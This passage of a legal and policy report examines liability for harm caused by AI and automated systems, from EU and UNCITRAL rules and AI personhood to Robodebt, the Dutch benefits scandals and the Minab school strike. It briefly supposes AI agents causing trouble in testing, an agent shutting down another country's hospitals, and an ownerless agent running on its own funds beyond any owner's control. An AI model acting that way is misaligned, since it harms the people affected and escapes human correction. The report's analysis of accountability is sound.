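The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of these cases. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure and presumed that the fault led to the AI system's output. The proposal could have covered discrimination as well as physical harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

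Pressure to revive the idea grew after AI agents caused trouble, in some cases during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new approach. Testing may be one of those gaps, because a company can defend against a product liability claim by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

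Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that parties that normally support the Commission's president disagree about new rules on AI liability. A Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is fair, but someone injured by a charger is already well protected, and people wrongly refused loans because of a model's output most need a new law.

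In Italy, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 allows people harmed by an AI system to obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation, and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

### The model law on automated contracting

Contract law raises the simpler question of whose act it is when software makes a deal. In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a text that countries can copy into their own legislation. The UN General Assembly's record of the model law shows that the Assembly recommended it to states without a vote.

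Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 1,000. Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance to whom such an order is attributed. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who used the system to place orders, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article protects the wholesaler if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected. Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law solely on the ground that it used an automated system.

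UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. It also separates attribution from liability, much as the rules on state responsibility separate attribution from breach. Even if the order is attributed to the wholesaler, the wholesaler may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

The model law covers only contracts, so it does not apply to a benefit decision or an air strike. Courts can reach a similar result without it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

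### Whether the space treaty could be copied for AI

All these rules make a company or user responsible for what software does. States can also agree to pay compensation themselves, even for damage that a private company causes, as they did in the 1972 Space Liability Convention.

A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if it took care to prevent it. If its satellite hits another country's satellite in space, the state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The stricter rule for damage on the ground makes sense because people there, unlike satellite operators, never agreed to the risk.

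Several countries can be launching states for the same satellite, including the one that paid for the launch and the one whose territory the rocket left from. The victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. It presents the claim through diplomatic channels, and if the two sides cannot settle within a year, either can ask for a claims commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

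In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. The convention's fault standard has been less useful. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, neither government made a claim under it.

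A similar treaty for AI would work best for a rare disaster that crosses a border. If an AI agent from one country shut down hospitals in another, the agent's home state could currently argue that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. Absolute liability would remove that defence. It would also give the state a reason to make AI companies buy insurance, as many countries require of private launch companies. If two banks' trading agents damaged each other, liability could still depend on fault, because both banks chose to use them.

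The convention would be difficult to copy in other respects. A rocket takes off from one place, and other countries can usually detect the launch, but a company may train a model in one country and run it in a second for a customer who has modified it in a third. Negotiators could make the developer's home state liable, but that state would be unlikely to agree to pay for what strangers do with a model that anyone can download.

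The space treaty also excludes claims by a launching state's own citizens, and its definition of damage covers injury and property damage but not lost income. Either rule would exclude the claimants in the benefits case. Diplomats also could not handle thousands of AI claims a year, and they have very little experience with satellite claims.

### The case for making an AI system a legal person

One suggestion is to make the AI system itself the defendant when no state will pay and nobody can find the company. This would require a change in the law. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects.

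One account distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law creates companies and can dissolve them, whereas human beings exist regardless of the law, which merely recognises them. Proposals to make AI systems liable usually treat them like companies, able to own money and be sued but with no right to vote or to life. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they cause.

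In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a practical case for holding an AI system itself liable. They think asking which rights and duties would solve a problem is more useful than asking whether an AI is conscious. Their example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is unreachable. A court could likewise take the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

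If the agent had €300,000 and had caused €2 million of damage, its victims could share the €300,000. That would benefit them, but it probably doesn't require personhood. Alexander and colleagues point out that a lawsuit against a ship does not make the ship a person. American courts have also heard a case against 422 casks of wine. Suing property directly lets a court deal with it when the owner is absent or unknown, so legislators could extend this procedure to an AI agent's bank account while still treating the agent as an object.

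Countries can set up a compensation fund for victims without making AI systems legal persons. In the EU, drivers' insurers commonly finance a body that compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers, even though cars are not legal persons. The EU's new product liability directive similarly lets member states use compensation schemes when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent.

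Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system as an object tied to an identified person or company. This would help with registered agents, but presumably not with an agent whose creator wanted to stay hidden.

### The objections

Legal personhood for an AI system could protect the people who profit from it. A company might set up a risky trading agent as a separate legal person, give it €10,000, and collect its earnings every evening. If the agent caused a loss it couldn't cover, the company would argue that the victim could claim only against the agent. Companies already use subsidiaries this way, but a subsidiary has directors whom a court can question. Legislators could require each AI person to carry insurance, but they could just as easily require the company to carry it.

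An AI system may also be impossible to punish. A fine works on a company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. An agent with no owner might change its behaviour to protect its funds if it pursued money as a goal, but a court would need evidence of this before relying on a fine. Seizing the agent's funds and switching it off would do little to punish it, but would still be worthwhile because the money could compensate victims and the shutdown would prevent more harm.

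Pope Leo XIV raised a broader objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He is right about the ordinary case, in which a company or agency chose to use the system and has an incentive to shift the blame. The objection is weaker for Leibo and colleagues' ownerless agent, because there may be no living person whose responsibility legal personhood could obscure.

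The case for treating an AI as a legal person could become stronger for reasons unrelated to liability. Alexander and colleagues think some future systems could make it harder for the law to treat them as objects, for instance if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. For now, personhood would add little to the compensation that seizure, insurance and a fund would provide.

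### The seller in the benefits case

Suppose the claimant who lost €1,800 in benefits sues the model's seller under the new directive. Most of what happened to her is outside it:

| Loss | Whether the directive covers it |
|---|---|
| The €1,800 in benefits | No, because it is only lost money |
| Her rented flat | No, because losing a tenancy is not damage to property |
| Worse treatment because of her origin | No, although discrimination law may cover it |
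| Depression that a doctor diagnoses | Possibly, along with the cost of treatment and any wages she loses through it |

Even for her depression, the seller would argue that the directive concerns safety and that a wrong benefit recommendation is inaccurate rather than unsafe. If the agency bought the model in 2025, the seller would also argue that the new rules do not apply. But the seller could not reduce her compensation by blaming the reviewer who approved the suspension.

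She could instead claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial loss. But its main duties fall on the agency, because the agency decides why and how to use her data. A seller that only runs the model on the agency's instructions has narrower duties. A negligence claim is not promising either, because courts in countries such as England and Germany seldom compensate someone for purely financial loss if they had no contract with the defendant.

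A discrimination claim may be brought more directly against the seller. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an American federal court let a job applicant continue a claim that a company selling screening software had acted as the employers' agent, but it did not decide whether the company was liable. Claimants of foreign origin, about whom the benefits model is wrong far more often, might try a similar argument if their national law allows it.

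The agency is better placed to recover money from the seller because it has a contract. Suppose the seller promised no more than 30 errors a day and the model makes 80. Over 250 working days, that is 12,500 errors too many. The agency cannot claim the benefits it repays, because it would have owed them anyway. It can claim the cost of correcting the mistakes, which at €200 each would be €2.5 million. If the contract caps the seller's liability at €1 million, taxpayers pay the remaining €1.5 million.

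Under the Guiding Principles, the seller should help remedy the harm if it contributed to it, for example by hiding the model's higher error rate for claimants of foreign origin. A claimant can cite the Principles but cannot sue on them. Making the model a legal person would not help her either, because it would have only the money the seller chose to give it.

### The maker of the targeting system

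Families in the strike case would find it even harder to sue the manufacturer, at least in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. It reasoned that the makers owed no duty of care to people harmed by combat operations.

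The EU directive has no express exception for weapons. But a family outside the EU would first have to show that an EU country's law governed the claim, and then that the system was defective. The maker would reply that it had told the army about the 5% error rate. That reply would be weaker if the maker had known, but not mentioned, that one in five of the vehicles the system proposed at night was a mistake.

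## Bringing a claim: records, courts and what past cases produced

The claimant who lost €1,800 and the families in the strike case may fail even with good legal arguments, because the authority each wants to sue holds most of the evidence, and the court best suited to each claim may lack jurisdiction.

### Records to create before deployment

Nobody can reconstruct an automated decision later unless the authority planned for it. Sellers update their models, databases change overnight, and a reviewer who checks 500 files a day will not remember one of them. Before a public authority switches a system on, it should make sure that it will keep:

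- the version of the software behind each output, with its thresholds and settings
- the inputs as they stood at the time
- the output, including any score or confidence level
- what the reviewer saw, for how long, and which documents she could open
- the reasons for the decision, in terms specific to this person or target
- the names of the person who made the decision and the person who approved the system's use
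- the legal review, with the test results and known error rates.

One missing record can defeat a claim. Suppose the seller says it fixed the double counting of partners' incomes in March. If the agency recorded version numbers, the claimant can show that the old version handled her file, but without them she can only suspect it.

The records also have to last long enough to support a claim. The EU's AI Act will require authorities that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, once those rules apply, but that is too short for many claims. CK, the woman refused a €10 phone contract in Austria, was still seeking an explanation more than five years after a court first ruled for her. It is safer to keep the records until the time limit for claims has passed.

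Hardly anyone outside the government can see military records, which is also a problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a partial solution for cyber weapons. A government would have to notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that the government had established internally who deployed the system and who was in command, and that it had assessed proportionality. It would also state the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects.

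The committee could hold a closed session to question the officials who carried out the review, and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues reason that a misleading written notice is easy to produce, but several officials would struggle to keep up a false account under questioning. They know of no direct test of this.

Existing law is an obstacle because the statutes that give these committees access to secrets often keep current operations from them. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all. Britain's may normally review one only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Of the six countries' oversight bodies that Malik and colleagues compared, at most one, the pair of intelligence committees in the US Congress, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for operations run as covert action. The Pentagon briefs Congress on military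 cyber operations once a quarter, although it must report a raid to kill or capture a particular person within 48 hours.

Malik and colleagues propose a compromise based on Canada's. A minister could postpone the committee's review while the operation was running, but would have to give reasons and allow the review afterwards. This seems workable, and it would give someone outside the executive a dated record. It would not give victims a right to see that record, and it would have to be extended to physical weapons before it could help in the strike case.

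### Where to bring the claim

| Forum | Who can bring a case | Main obstacles | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| National court | Usually the person harmed | Immunity, secrecy, cost and special protection for the armed forces | Compensation, or an order to change or stop a practice |
| Regional human rights court | Usually an individual, against a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction | The claimant must try national remedies first, and the treaty may not cover harm abroad | A binding judgment, often with modest compensation |
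| UN treaty body | An individual, against a state that accepts complaints | Many states do not accept them | Findings that carry weight but do not formally bind |
| International Court of Justice | A state, against another state | Both states must have consented | A binding judgment between the states |
| International Criminal Court | The prosecutor, against an individual | Limited jurisdiction, and proof of intent and knowledge | A conviction, and reparations from the convicted person |

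The benefits claimant has the easier route because she is suing her own government. She would start in a national tribunal. If she lost her final appeal in a Council of Europe country, she would have four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. She could instead complain to the UN Human Rights Committee if the state accepts its complaints procedure. The Netherlands and Australia accept it, but the United Kingdom and the United States do not. Both bodies would normally reject her complaint if she had skipped an effective remedy at home.

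The families in the strike case would probably rather sue in their own country's courts, but state immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging another country's military operations. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. If immunity covers war crimes, it very likely covers a mistaken air strike too.

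A state cannot plead this kind of immunity in its own courts, but its national law may still protect the armed forces, as American law did in the *Koohi* case over the Iranian airliner. Dutch law was more helpful to Afghans whose relatives died when the Netherlands bombed a walled farm compound at Chora in 2007. A court in The Hague held the state liable in 2022 because it had not adequately shown why its forces regarded the compound as a military target. A log of what the commander saw might have changed that result or strengthened the case against the state.

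Regional courts have been cautious about air strikes abroad. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because the people there were not within the attacking states' jurisdiction. In 2025 it held Russia responsible for attacks during its war in Ukraine, but it is still unclear whether an isolated strike by a state that holds no territory nearby would bring the victims within that state's jurisdiction.

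The ICJ can help families only if their government brings the case and the other state has consented, often through a clause in an older treaty. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner at issue in *Koohi*. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. Relatives who had lost in an American court could therefore still receive money.

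The International Criminal Court can try a commander from a non-member state if the strike hit the territory of a member state. A non-member state can also accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. Otherwise, the UN Security Council would have to refer the situation, and any of its five permanent members can veto a referral.

### Secrecy and the burden of proof

A claimant normally has to prove the facts she relies on. Courts sometimes relax this rule, because if they applied it strictly, an authority would benefit from buying software that nobody can inspect.

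Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, sued in the United States after the CIA mistook him for a terrorism suspect and held him in Afghanistan. American courts dismissed his claim because hearing it would have risked exposing state secrets. He then won at the European Court of Human Rights against Macedonia, whose agents had handed him over to the CIA. Once he had produced enough evidence to make his account credible, the court required the Macedonian government to explain events that it alone knew about. The government gave no satisfactory explanation, and in 2012 the court awarded him €60,000. A claimant who wants a court to make a government explain a software-assisted decision in the same way should collect letters, dates and other people's similar experiences before demanding the software's code.

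EU equality law has a rule that suits opaque scoring even better. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so obscure that women could not tell why they earned less. The EU's top court held that if a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Claimants of foreign origin in the benefits case could cite *Danfoss* by analogy, alongside the Czech schools judgment, without having to explain how the model produced its unequal error rates.

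The ICJ has been less consistent. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area, and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. But when Britain refused to hand over its naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

None of this helps a prosecutor much, since the accused is presumed innocent. If no log shows what the commander saw, a court may have to accept that she saw nothing alarming. Poor records can therefore protect an officer from conviction, even though they can also cause the state to lose a civil case, as it did over Chora.

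### Three welfare systems

Three failed systems, two Dutch and one Australian, often appear together in lists of AI scandals, although one of them used no AI:

| | Dutch childcare benefits | SyRI | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A machine-learning model picked some claims for officials to check | Data matching with a secret risk model | Simple averaging, no machine learning |
| People harmed | 43,753 parents officially recognised as victims by the end of 2025 | No official count | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts |
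| Money | About €1.8 billion awarded to parents in the main assessments | No compensation | A$751 million to repay, A$112 million in compensation, and A$475 million more agreed in 2025 |
| Individuals | A junior minister and later the cabinet resigned | No sanctions | Findings of misconduct, but no prosecution from the main corruption inquiry |

The Dutch figures come from the government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). The total is the number of parents assessed multiplied by their average award of €40,418. For Australia, a minister gave the figure of 433,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. The Federal Court gave the same number in its 2021 settlement judgment and put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more.

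#### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years the Dutch tax administration demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. Officials and judges read the law as requiring full repayment until the country's highest administrative court changed its interpretation in 2019. From 2013 the administration also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials checked high-scoring applications without knowing why the model had flagged them.

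The model therefore influenced whom officials investigated, but officials and the harsh reading of the law turned a mistake into a ruinous debt. A parent selected for checking by a person instead of the model would have owed just as much.

Recognised victims get back what the state wrongly collected, plus damages. According to Palmen, the damages are 25% of the amount at issue plus €500 for each half-year the problems lasted, and total compensation is at least €30,000. People who lost a home or a job can ask for more, but that part of the scheme has been slow. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied and 3,300 had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government estimated that one commission would need another 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000.

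Judges have struggled to speed this up. In June 2026 the highest administrative court found that decisions on actual losses had stalled completely. It stopped imposing penalty payments for delay because they made matters worse. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court refused to follow that ruling and set penalties of €50 a day, up to €15,000, because parents would otherwise have no means of enforcing a judgment. Both courts have a point, but a court can do little once an agency has more claims than it can process.

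Missing records made things worse for the parents. An MP recalled in Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026) that parents asked for their own files in November 2019 and a junior minister promised to provide them within a month. Parliament was still debating the undelivered files in March 2026.

The official number of victims is also disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims slowed as a result. The ministry will not ask for the money back. The figure of 43,753 is therefore a count of people the state agreed to compensate, and may be well above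 the number it harmed.

Some families went to court instead. In April 2023 a court in Almelo held the state liable to two parents for demanding repayment out of proportion to what they had done. Albers reports in *Rechter stelt staat aansprakelijk voor onrechtmatig handelen tegen toeslagenouders* that their lawyer called it the first civil ruling of its kind. The state had argued that its compensation scheme made a lawsuit unnecessary, but the court let the parents pursue losses that the scheme did not cover.

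In November 2026 a court in The Hague went further and held the state liable to a victim's children. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court relied on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires authorities to consider children's interests. The court stressed that the case was exceptional because the state had taken large sums from the family over eight years and could have foreseen the result. Most other victims' children therefore cannot assume that they would win.

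The Dutch state has answered for the childcare benefits affair mainly by paying out taxpayers' money. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but he led the next government too. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The data protection authority later fined the administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, a payment from one part of the state to another.

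#### SyRI

SyRI ("system risk indication"), a separate Dutch system, combined data on benefits, taxes, housing and other subjects from several public bodies to flag people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Campaign groups challenged the legislation behind it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

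The government told the court that SyRI did not use self-learning software, but it would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check. They did not have to settle the point, because a state must justify interfering with private life, and the court found the legislation too opaque to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The secrecy therefore counted against the state, and no one had to prove that a particular score was wrong.

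The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Nobody received compensation and no official lost a job. The ruling was still a better remedy in one respect than the billions in compensation in the childcare affair, because it stopped the system before thousands of people had to prove what they had lost. Campaigners in other countries may not be able to get the same result, because Dutch law let organisations sue without an individual victim and let the judges set aside a statute for violating a treaty. A British court, for example, can only declare that an Act of Parliament is incompatible with the Convention.

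#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. The scheme then treated the difference as a debt unless she could disprove it, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

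Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automated decisions can be dangerous without machine learning. It calculated debts by averaging, a simple method with an obvious flaw. The scheme did so much damage because the government applied an unlawful assumption to hundreds of thousands of people and made them prove they did not owe the money. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it later settled a class action. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised but admitted no legal liability, according to TRT World.

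Holding individuals to account took much longer. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, arguing that it could not grant a remedy or impose a sanction, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell at the first* reports that the NACC reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully withdrawing from that decision.

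In March 2026 the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two senior public servants. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal for the cabinet, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four people, including Morrison.

The NACC did not refer either official for prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial. Witnesses speak more freely when prosecutors cannot use their words, but this protection may leave less evidence for a court. Australia's public service commissioner separately found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. Only those still working in the public service could face penalties such as fines and demotions.

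Both public servants' misconduct lay in misleading people who might have stopped the scheme, not in operating software. An investigator should therefore ask for the legal advice and the briefings to ministers as well as the logs.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission, citing Iranian officials, put the number of children at about 120. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said some personnel knew within hours that US forces had hit the school.

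The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls separated the two by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. An image from December 2025 shows people in front of the school, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

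#### The disputed role of AI

The Los Angeles Times, citing unnamed officials, reports that the site was entered into Maven Smart System while still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven, a Palantir product, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers plan strikes. It cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why.

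The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and no such team reviewed the school. The team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denied that it had to vouch for the data or spot gaps in the intelligence, and said that nothing showed its software had failed. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that software could have made such a check, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

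Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). If the company that makes the model cannot tell, families would need the military's logs to find out.

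The false classification was years old, and no public source shows that an AI model invented it or chose the school by itself. Software seems to have let the military act on bad information faster, while some users wrongly assumed that it was checking that information. How the software was used matters for preventing another such strike, but much less for state responsibility, because the armed forces' attack is the state's act whatever they used to plan it.

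#### The inquiries and who has answered

In September 2026, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, had not adequately verified it, and had acted recklessly. The Pentagon officials instead stressed that the building's classification was outdated. Both accounts could be true, but only the targeting file would show what the person who approved the strike believed.

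"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Recklessness might be enough for a conviction in some national courts, but probably not at the International Criminal Court. The mission's report is not binding, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that international courts could eventually use it as evidence. The White House dismissed the report, and a spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

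The Pentagon had not published the findings of its own inquiry by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Defense secretary Pete Hegseth had promised in March to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

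The UN mission called for full compensation, but the families have few ways to obtain it. An American court would probably dismiss a claim, as one did in *Koohi*. Iran cannot easily bring a case at the ICJ, as it did over the airliner, because the United States ended the 1955 friendship treaty that had given the Court jurisdiction over many of their disputes. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction, but the prosecutor could then also investigate Iranian officials, whom the UN mission accused of crimes against humanity during the crackdown on protests. By late November 2026, nobody had publicly been held accountable for the deaths at the school.
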